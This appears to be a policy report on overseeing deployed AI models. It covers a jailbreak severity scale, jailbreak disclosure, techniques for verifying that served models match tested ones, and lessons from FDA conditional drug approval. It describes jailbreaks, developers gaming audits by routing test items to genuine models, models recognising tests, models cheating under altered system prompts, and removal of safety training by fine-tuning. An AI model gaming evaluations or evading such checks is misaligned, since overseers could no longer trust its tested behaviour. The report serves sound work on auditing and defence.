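| New classifier | Share of attempts with Amazon's technique that it blocks | "Over 99%" is a result, not a required minimum | None | Tests by Anthropic; CAISI also tested the safeguards | Commerce Department approved the return | None stated if the rate falls |
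| Early government access | Gain in abilities relevant to national security | A "material" advance | Before broad release, with no minimum length | Government's own tests | Designated government partners test | None stated if the tests go badly |
| Sharing information on safeguards | Jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | "Significant" | "Quickly" | Anthropic's investigations | Anthropic notifies officials | Government can test any new safeguard |
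| Joint research | Staff and computing power | None | None | None | Anthropic | None |
| Common industry standard | To be developed | To be developed | None | To be developed | Government and developers | Voluntary |
| Response to the most severe jailbreaks | Severity | The most severe class | At once, after confirmation | Reports that a new team monitors around the clock | Anthropic confirms the severity | Anthropic begins preliminary countermeasures |

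Early access is the most useful of these, because officials can test the safeguards themselves before the public gets a model. But they could find a serious jailbreak and have no agreed right to delay the release. The promise to share information is also hard to enforce, because a developer and an official could reasonably disagree about whether a jailbreak was significant or whether a week was quick. Joint research may be valuable, but it doesn't limit how anyone uses a model.

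For now, the possibility of another order is the main means of enforcing these promises. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. That is a deterrent, but developers can't tell from it which failure would lead to which response. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules for all companies.

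Anthropic has since made the limit on users more systematic. In October it launched an expanded programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for, and began moving the Glasswing partners into one of them.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The company whose researchers had reported the jailbreak was therefore helping to write the standard for rating future ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

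The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Expert-level output, or a significant gain in speed for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing that existing tools don't provide |
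| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Many different tasks | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs expert prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Already public | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

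If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include that a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, that the developer has no quick fix, or that attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. The rule against lowering the level protects against a developer talking it down, though the developer could still argue for lower scores on the four axes.

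Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used Java logging tool. In its example, a jailbreak lets a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can. The capability gain is high because the attacker learns of a serious flaw they could not otherwise have found. If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, but the assessor could still raise the final level because so many systems use Log4j. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

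By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right. The government would then have had to dispute that score, for example by showing that Fable had found something the weaker models missed. That would have been a much narrower argument than the one in June, and a neutral tester could have settled much of it by giving each model the same code.

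Because the baseline moves, each new jailbreak could score low while the total danger grows as models improve together. The Log4Shell example doesn't show this problem because defenders now know about that flaw and have patches for it, so the danger has fallen along with the capability gain. If several weak models could all find an unpatched flaw, jailbreaking a stronger model to find it would still add little, but the systems would remain exposed. Anthropic's old biological threshold avoided this problem by comparing every model with the resources of 2023. A government using the CJS scale would need a second measure with a fixed baseline to detect a danger that all the leading models share.

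A score can also quickly become outdated. If Amazon's researchers had published their prompts, the discoverability score would have risen to its maximum, but the jailbreak would have stayed at CJS-0 because Anthropic's rule assigns that level to any jailbreak with a capability gain of zero. Publishing a more serious jailbreak could raise its level immediately, so a condition based on the scale should require a new assessment whenever a technique becomes public.

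### What each level requires

Anthropic has tied only one specific action to the scale. For the most severe class, presumably CJS-4, it will begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is that severe. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the countermeasures would start very late. Anthropic hasn't said which levels are "significant" enough to report to the government. The draft does not commit the government to anything, so officials could still suspend a model over a CJS-0 finding.

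CNAS published its proposals on 26 June, before the draft scale appeared. Its main criticism was that the government had no standing process for handling jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and judge how serious it is. This would have addressed the dispute over Fable, because officials themselves would have run the comparison with weaker models. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

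CNAS would judge a jailbreak's severity partly by how many kinds of request it unlocks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could obtain the technique. These criteria are close to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. CNAS's fourth criterion, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that an agent carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although it could greatly affect what an attacker can do with a model like Fable.

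CNAS also lists increasingly strong responses, from fixing the jailbreak, through wider changes to the safeguards and identity checks, to ending public access. The table attaches duties of this kind to the CJS levels, but the duties and deadlines are invented.

| Level | Developer's duty | Government's duty |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Keep a record of the report and the comparison with other tools | Take no action against the model without publishing a reason |
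| CJS-1 | Fix the jailbreak within 30 days | The same |
| CJS-2 | Notify CAISI within 72 hours and fix the jailbreak within seven days | Test the fix within seven days |
| CJS-3 | Limit the affected tasks to verified users within 24 hours | Confirm or revise the level within three days |
| CJS-4 | Suspend public access at once | Restore access when CAISI confirms that the fix works |

Such a table would give developers a reason to set up identity checks before release, because without them they would have to block the affected tasks for everyone at CJS-3. The limits on the government matter as much as those on the developer, because a company has less reason to hide a minor jailbreak if it knows the whole model won't be suspended over it.

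The largest remaining question is who assigns the level. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, support the scale but object to developers rating jailbreaks of their own models. They argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overrode the expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the override would be counted in published statistics. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system, but developers do have the conflict of interest that he and Barton-Cooper describe.

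A scale is of little use if reports don't reach developers. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of biological and chemical jailbreaks, but researchers must sign agreements that can stop them from telling anyone else, even after the developer has fixed the problem. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, only one of those companies may therefore learn of it.

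Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much better in this respect. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. They can also warn other developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the channel covers only one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports about every developer's models, and to notify the government and all the affected companies at the same time. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

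Developers have begun to converge on how to describe jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Five months after the order, both systems were still proposals, and developers and the government had yet to agree on who would assign the ratings and what each rating would require.

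## Checking later whether a claim about a model still holds

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. To check in December whether this was still true, someone would need to find out whether the model and safeguards in use were the ones Anthropic had tested, whether they still performed as well, and whether the records of their use were complete. A claim can fail any one of these checks even if it passes the others. The tested model may behave differently because the developer has changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), and a model may appear to behave well only because some of its traffic was not logged.

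### Whether the deployed model is the tested one

A developer can identify a model exactly by publishing a hash of its weights, a short string calculated from the weights file with a standard formula. Changing one number in the file changes the string, so an auditor who has the file can confirm that it is the tested version. But most users only send text to a server and get text back, and the hash doesn't show which file produced the reply.

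Outsiders can instead compare the replies with those of a trusted copy. They can't expect an exact match, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on what else the server is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next word, and gave 80 different answers. Replies can also differ because honest companies use different settings or add their own instructions. A useful test has to allow for these differences and still detect a different model.

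*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to catch companies that answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. The auditor runs each reply through a copy of the advertised model and scores how unlikely the wording is under that model. An honest company's settings can shift the scores of the whole batch together, so the auditor first corrects for that shift. Individual replies from another model still stand out after the correction. The auditor counts the replies that score more than three standard deviations above typical and compares that count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the advertised model.

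The researchers tried this on 26 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and simulated cheating by mixing in real replies from other models. With 200 requests per audit, no honest service set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. The table shows how often these audits caught a service that replaced 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's replies.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
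|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its own developer | 42% | 0% |

The test detected the previous release, running on its developer's own servers, only 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the long replies replaced. This is the most worrying result for a deployment condition, because a developer that quietly swapped versions would probably use a closely related model. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, which developers of closed models don't give out.

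Audits flagged one company that adds its own system prompt 79% of the time when replies were short and 99% when they were long. These flags are useful for a safety condition, because a few lines of text greatly changed how often the models in Kouremetis's study cheated. A customer looking only for fraud might consider them false alarms.

Compressed versions of a model, which store each weight less precisely to save money, can be even harder to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish compressed models' replies from the originals', but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

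Evidence suggests that some resellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services had been used in 187 research papers. Of 24 services tested from three popular resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its replies to chosen prompts. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Neither result proves which model was running, because fingerprints are probabilistic and an unstable service can also score badly.

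A regulator may be able to detect changes to a model without identifying it, by recording a baseline when the developer completes its tests and comparing later responses with it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token, or piece of text, in the reply. They flagged 36 likely changes at six of the ten companies they followed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. It would cost about 14 cents a year for one service at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, disclosed these probabilities.

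Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that doesn't need them. They look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They tried the method on 131 services and found such prompts for most of them in fewer than 1,500 requests. Neither method can distinguish new weights from new server software, so a detected change should lead to a repeat test before any penalty.

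If the developer cooperates, the check can be much stricter. A model picks among likely tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Karvonen and colleagues found that a verifier with the seed and a trusted copy of the model could predict over 98% of the tokens, and that 300 tokens were enough to detect heavy compression of the model almost perfectly. A regulator's staff could run this check on the developer's premises without taking the weights away.

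Secure hardware can link the hash to the reply. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip uses a key that never leaves it to sign a record, called an attestation, of the software running there. This record can include a hash of the model's weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer loads encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code, and neither sees the other's material. The system runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code. It can later attach an attestation to each reply, so a customer can check that the reply came from the model with that score.

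Their prototype ran a small Llama model in a sealed environment on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same work cost $2.61 without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have this protection built in, and Cai and colleagues found that it reduced total output by less than 3% when a chip handled 64 requests at once. But the largest models need many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection could not yet cover several at once. Users also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware.

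An attestation covers only what the developer includes in it. While Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges, a hash of the model's weights would still have matched the expected value. A condition should therefore also require hashes of the classifiers and the system prompt.

### Whether it still behaves as reported

Suppose a developer reported 5 failures in 1,000 trials, and an auditor who repeats the test a year later finds 12. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would produce 12 or more failures in only about 0.5% of repeats. But the original 5 also depended on chance, so the true rate may have been above 0.5% all along.

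A fair comparison starts with the total of 17 failures. If the rate has not changed, each failure was equally likely to fall in either run, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more in the second run is

(6,188 + 2,380 + 680 + 136 + 17 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁷ = 9,402 ÷ 131,072 ≈ 7.2%

By the usual 5% standard, the auditor can't conclude that the model has become worse. One more failure would have been enough, because the chance of 13 or more out of 18 is 4.8%.

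The developer can't conclude that the model is unchanged either, since the same results are consistent with a sevenfold rise in the failure rate. If every inconclusive repeat counted as a pass, developers would have an incentive to run small tests. If the true failure rate had risen to 1.2%, a repeat of 1,000 trials would produce at least 13 failures only about 42% of the time.

Running more trials in the repeat test has limited value because the original test is still small. Even if the auditor found 120 failures in 10,000 new trials, an unchanged model would produce a difference at least that large between the two tests 2.5% of the time. The developer should therefore keep the tested version so the auditor can run both versions again. At the same failure rates, 5,000 trials of each version would give about 25 and 60 failures, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000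 comparisons.

Results for individual items can also settle the question. Suppose the auditor reused the original items and all 5 of the old failures recurred. Seven items would then have changed, all from pass to fail, and the probability of that happening by chance is only 1 in 128. If the 5 old failures had passed and 12 other items had failed, the probability would be 7.2% again. An auditor who has only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

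With enough trials, an auditor could also detect a rise from 0.50% to 0.52%, which would hardly justify suspending a model. The condition therefore needs a tolerance, the largest rise it permits. If the condition allows the rate to double, each failure may be twice as likely to occur in the new run as in the old one. At that limit, 12 or more of the 17 failures would occur in the new run 48% of the time, so the auditor has no evidence of a breach. It would take 24 failures in the new run to show that the rate had more than doubled.

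*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) combines a tolerance with repeated checks. The auditor gives the same prompts to the certified version and the current one, and a program scores each reply from 0 to 1. Starting with one unit of imaginary money, the auditor bets that the scores differ by more than the tolerance. If they don't, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the model has changed by more than the tolerance. The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero, the test caught even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts, and gave false alarms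 less than 5% of the time.

Developers may recognise test items they have seen before. Cai and colleagues describe how a company could detect well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model while giving ordinary users a cheaper one. A developer could also train a model on published items. An auditor can keep some items secret and publish a hash of them at the start, to prove later that nobody swapped in harder ones. Unless the test runs in a sealed environment, each use sends the items to the developer's servers, so the auditor needs a large pool and should retire items after use. Running new items on the original version of the model would show whether they are harder than the old ones. Even if the items are secret, a model may still recognise a test by its style.

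### Whether the records are complete

Counts of real incidents depend on logs that the developer writes and stores. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to a regulator every hour, the regulator can prove it if the developer later rewrites older entries. By arranging the hashes in a tree, the developer can also show an auditor one entry from a log of a million, prove with about 20 hashes that it belongs there, and keep the rest private.

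Auditors can check whether a log is missing requests by sending ordinary-looking requests of their own and looking for them in it. If the log misses 1% of requests at random, 300 test requests give a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading developers, recommends random samples of logs and an account of how the company used its computing power, though it warns that producing such an account is technically difficult. The auditor should choose which entries to read, and only after the developer has handed over the hash. Auditors should also compare the number of runs with the number of transcripts. That comparison might have revealed that Anthropic's first search for break-ins left out some transcripts.

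A cryptographic proof can show that a stated model produced a stated result, without requiring trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then turns the model's calculation into many equations and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights satisfy them for the given input and output. The method relies on random challenges that a false claim would almost certainly fail. Producing the proof is slow, but anyone can check it in seconds.

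*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the overhead of several systems. The systems used different hardware and security levels, so the figures in the table are only roughly comparable.

| What the developer proves | Model size (parameters) | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Newly generated text | 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
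| Newly generated text, according to the company Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

At 803 seconds per pass and one pass per trial, one graphics chip would need about nine days to prove a 1,000-trial test of a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a million tasks a day would take about 9,300 chips, and the leading models are probably much larger than this one. Attestable's reported speed per token is about 20 times higher, for a model more than twice the size. If other systems can match that speed, cost will soon no longer be a good reason to leave test results unproven, though proving all traffic would still be expensive.

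*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving an evaluation. The auditor picks the inputs, and the developer proves that the committed model achieves a claimed score on them. For a 512-token challenge, the main calculations took 15.7 seconds with a model of 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds with one about 100 times as large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the developer commits to every intermediate value of a run but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the verifier has to assume that a different model would produce recognisably different values.

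Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the test was good. A developer could also run a test 20 times and prove only the best result. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the test items and the random seed after the developer has committed to the weights.

### Writing a claim that someone can prove false

A version of the claim about 5 failures in 1,000 that an auditor could refute might look like this, with invented details.

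| Part | What the claim states | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Agent 2.1, with hashes of its weights and classifiers | The developer says the auditor tested a different model |
| System prompt | The full text, held by the auditor | A few added lines change the failure rate |
| Tools | Web browser and file access, but no email | A new tool makes new failures possible |
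| Test items | 1,000 tasks from a pool of 20,000, half of them secret, with a published hash | The second set is easier or harder |
| Grader | A named model with fixed instructions; two people confirm each failure | A stricter grader finds more failures in the same replies |
| Number of trials | 1,000 originally and 5,000 in any repeat, with one attempt at each task | Someone reports only the best of several attempts |
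| Tolerance | A true rate of up to 1%; 63 or more failures in the repeat refute the claim | Each side chooses a limit after seeing the result |

A model that failed exactly 1% of the time would have 63 or more failures in about 4% of repeats, while one that failed 1.5% of the time would reach that count in about 93%. A regulator could adjust these numbers for more serious failures, but should do so before the repeat.

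### Updates, fine-tuning and privacy

Frequent updates can make a claim about a model obsolete before anyone checks it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest and costs the most to renew, while assurance about access controls or board oversight lasts longer. A changed hash could therefore trigger a short automatic test, with a full repeat if the result is poor or the update is large. The auditor should compare each update with the version in the original claim, not just with the previous update.

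When customers fine-tune a model, they create a version that the developer never tested, and outsiders may not notice the change. In the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues, all three detection methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. A developer that hosts the tuned version already has the addition, so it can run the repeat test before putting that version into service. Proving that the training followed an agreed procedure would be much slower. At the speeds in the table, proving 1,000 training steps would take 34 to 69 hours, and the proof wouldn't show how the resulting model behaves.

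Logs hold customers' private information, so auditors can't simply take copies. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access and clean rooms, which are isolated workspaces for examining sensitive material. Another option is to run an agreed counting program in secure hardware and release only the totals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried broadly similar protected evaluations, but only on small systems outside production. If a developer has promised to delete a customer's data immediately, the count has to happen before deletion, because no one can recover a deleted entry's contents from its hash.

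### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can check the hash of an open-weight model's file, but almost nothing else in this section works for such models. Private users keep no logs for an auditor to sample. They can change the system prompt and leave out the classifiers, and nobody can recall their copies. Refusal training offers little protection, since Richter and colleagues removed it from all three of their models by fine-tuning.

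Testers should therefore assume before release that users will remove the safeguards, and should test fine-tuned versions that lack them. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only after an agreed amount of use without serious incidents. Even then, the findings would have to cover every later use, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature.

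After release, a regulator can set conditions for companies that host the model, such as the services in the *API-TAIL* study. These conditions could cover a lot of ordinary use, but an attacker could avoid them by running a private copy. If the main danger comes from a few skilled attackers, only a condition that prevents the release reliably limits them.

### Outside audit or technical proof

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for outside auditors whose access increases with the stakes, and describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which might cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely trust the company's statements. At the second, which could cost $1 million or more, they spend months gathering direct evidence and confirm that the model they examine is the one in use, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The third gives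 them full access for several years. The fourth adds hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs and is meant to work even if the company is determined to deceive the auditors, but it isn't feasible today. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and soon the second for the most advanced systems.

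Supporters of technical proof think auditors who depend on a company's goodwill can't catch a company that wants to cheat. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method lets outsiders reliably detect a determined cheat, and see secure hardware as the most robust alternative. Schnabl and colleagues want audits that work even when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. Xia and colleagues focus on cryptographic proofs because they don't require trust in the hardware either.

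Which side is right depends on whether the condition has to guard against mistakes or cheating. Anthropic's inactive classifiers and overlooked transcripts look like mistakes. An auditor with good access could have found both, but a proof that the right weights had produced each reply wouldn't have revealed either. Technical proof is more valuable when a developer has strong reasons to cheat and can restrict what auditors see, as might happen under an agreement between the United States and China. For most conditions, regulators could start by requiring hashes, tamper-evident logs and a stored copy of the tested version. These cost little, and a developer that hasn't kept them from the start can't produce them when a dispute begins.

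## Conditional drug approval and how well its conditions are kept

A complete log can prove that a developer has broken a condition, but a regulator still has to act on the proof. The history of American drug approval gives some idea of how often regulators do. Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell certain medicines for serious diseases before showing that patients benefit, provided that they produce the evidence later. About half have finished late, and a few were still working on it more than a decade after approval.

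### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval, the FDA's conditional route, grew out of the AIDS crisis. Ordinary trials measure how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage. The U.S. Code section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires that an effect on the surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA can also rely on an early clinical result if it is likely to predict a more important later one. An AI test before release is also a surrogate, because it substitutes for observing how the system behaves in use.

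After approval, the company normally has to run a confirmatory trial to check whether the predicted benefit is real. The FDA must set the terms of this trial by the day it approves the drug, and they can include enrolment targets, the study protocol and a completion date. The company then reports on its progress about every 180 days, and the FDA has to publish the reports (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Accelerated approval*).

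The FDA may withdraw approval on any of four grounds: the company fails to run the trial with due diligence, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe or effective, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. Before withdrawing approval, the agency must explain its reasons, offer a meeting and a written appeal, and publish a response to public comments. If the company asks, it must also consult an advisory committee, unless one has already advised on the matter.

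A confirmatory trial therefore has all six parts of a checkable condition, including a named decision-maker and a severe consequence. But under the statute the FDA "may" withdraw approval, so a missed deadline or failed trial has no automatic effect.

The FDA can also withdraw approval for one use of a drug and leave its other approved uses in place. On 30 September 2026 it withdrew Zepzelca's accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because the confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. The drug's separate approval as a maintenance treatment still stands (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). An AI regulator could likewise stop an agent from doing database work while leaving it available for other work.

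### Safety studies and restricted distribution

A 2007 law gave the FDA two further powers, which also apply to drugs with ordinary approval. It can order a company to study a suspected safety problem after approval, and it can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme to control a drug's known dangers. The strictest of these programmes restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. For example, because the acne drug isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, prescribers, pharmacies and patients must all register, and a patient who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test before the pharmacist can dispense it.

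A restriction on distribution applies at every sale, so the pharmacist does not dispense the drug if the patient has no test result. But a study ordered for later can fall years behind while sales continue.

The safety study required for Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, progressed slowly. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that FDA experts argued against approving the drug, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency approved it in 2021 and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to investigate. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug.

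It is unclear whether the 2007 law made the FDA faster overall. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no significant change in the time to the first safety action after approval, although some actions came earlier.

### The reforms of 2022

Congress strengthened accelerated approval in December 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA had approved the drug in 2021 based on a surrogate measure, the removal of plaque from the brain. Its advisers had voted against ordinary approval, and three of them resigned after the decision. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes that the company had nine years to complete the confirmatory trial.

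The reforms required progress reports twice a year instead of annually and set out the faster withdrawal procedure. They also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The agency says in its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), that it generally intends to use this power. A trial would count as under way if it had a realistic completion date, had begun enrolling patients, and had made enough progress for the agency to expect it to finish on time. The company would propose benchmarks in advance, such as the number of patients recruited or hospitals taking part. If recruitment looked especially difficult, the FDA might require full enrolment before approval.

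The agency had already begun to enforce this condition. In March 2024 it rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab over enrolment in the confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. A Regeneron executive complained that companies did not know what "well underway" meant, which was a fair objection because the condition set no threshold. But the agency refused approval when it had the most power, since Regeneron could not sell the drug for this use until it had satisfied the agency.

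An equivalent rule for AI would require the monitoring system to be running before release. The developer of the hypothetical agent would have to show that its reviewers were in place, that its detector could find planted workarounds, and that an outside auditor had access to the logs.

### Europe's one-year authorisation

The European Union has had its own version, the conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. It lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. To qualify, a medicine must address an unmet medical need, and its benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far. The company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine immediately must exceed the risk of not having those data yet. At each renewal, the company reports on the studies it owes, and the European Medicines Agency reassesses the medicine's benefits and risks.

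Annual renewal shifts some of the burden to the company. An American company can keep selling until the FDA has completed a withdrawal, including any appeal, whereas a European company must justify its authorisation every year. The difference is smaller in practice, because the authorisation stays valid while a renewal application is pending. Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. The European Medicines Agency first recommended against renewing it in September 2023. The European Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025, 18 months later, after re-examinations and its own request that the agency reconsider. In the scheme's first ten years, the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations and revoked none.

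A stricter rule would let permission lapse on the renewal date unless the regulator had approved an extension. That would be harsh on patients in the middle of treatment, but easier to justify for an AI agent whose customers could return to an earlier version.

### How many trials are late

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) counted missed deadlines in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*. They identified 177 trials required for 140 uses that the FDA approved between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to complete them. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had finished or come due, and 54 of those were late. Among cancer trials, 46% were late, compared with 15 of the 16 for other diseases.

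Half of the 54 late trials had eventually met the requirement, a median of one year after the deadline. In three cases, companies had withdrawn the drug's approval for that use. The other 24 were still incomplete, at a median of 1.8 years overdue. A year's delay is tolerable for some medicines, but the hypothetical agent, at a million tasks a day, would perform 365 million in that time.

Other counts look milder, mainly because they measure something different. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 applications approved since 1992 had incomplete trials, and that 35 of those 104 had a trial past its original completion date. The 35-of-104 figure leaves out trials that finished late and includes many that were not yet due. The worst four were between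 five and nearly 12 years overdue.

Moving a deadline can also make a late trial appear to be on time. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* examined 30 approvals that had gone unconfirmed for more than 3.2 years. It classed 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only under revised deadlines. A regulator should therefore publish the original deadline alongside any new one, with the reason for the change.

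The strongest evidence in companies' favour is a study of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. By the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Most companies seem to finish eventually, but the study was not limited to accelerated approval, and some of the completed trials may have finished late.

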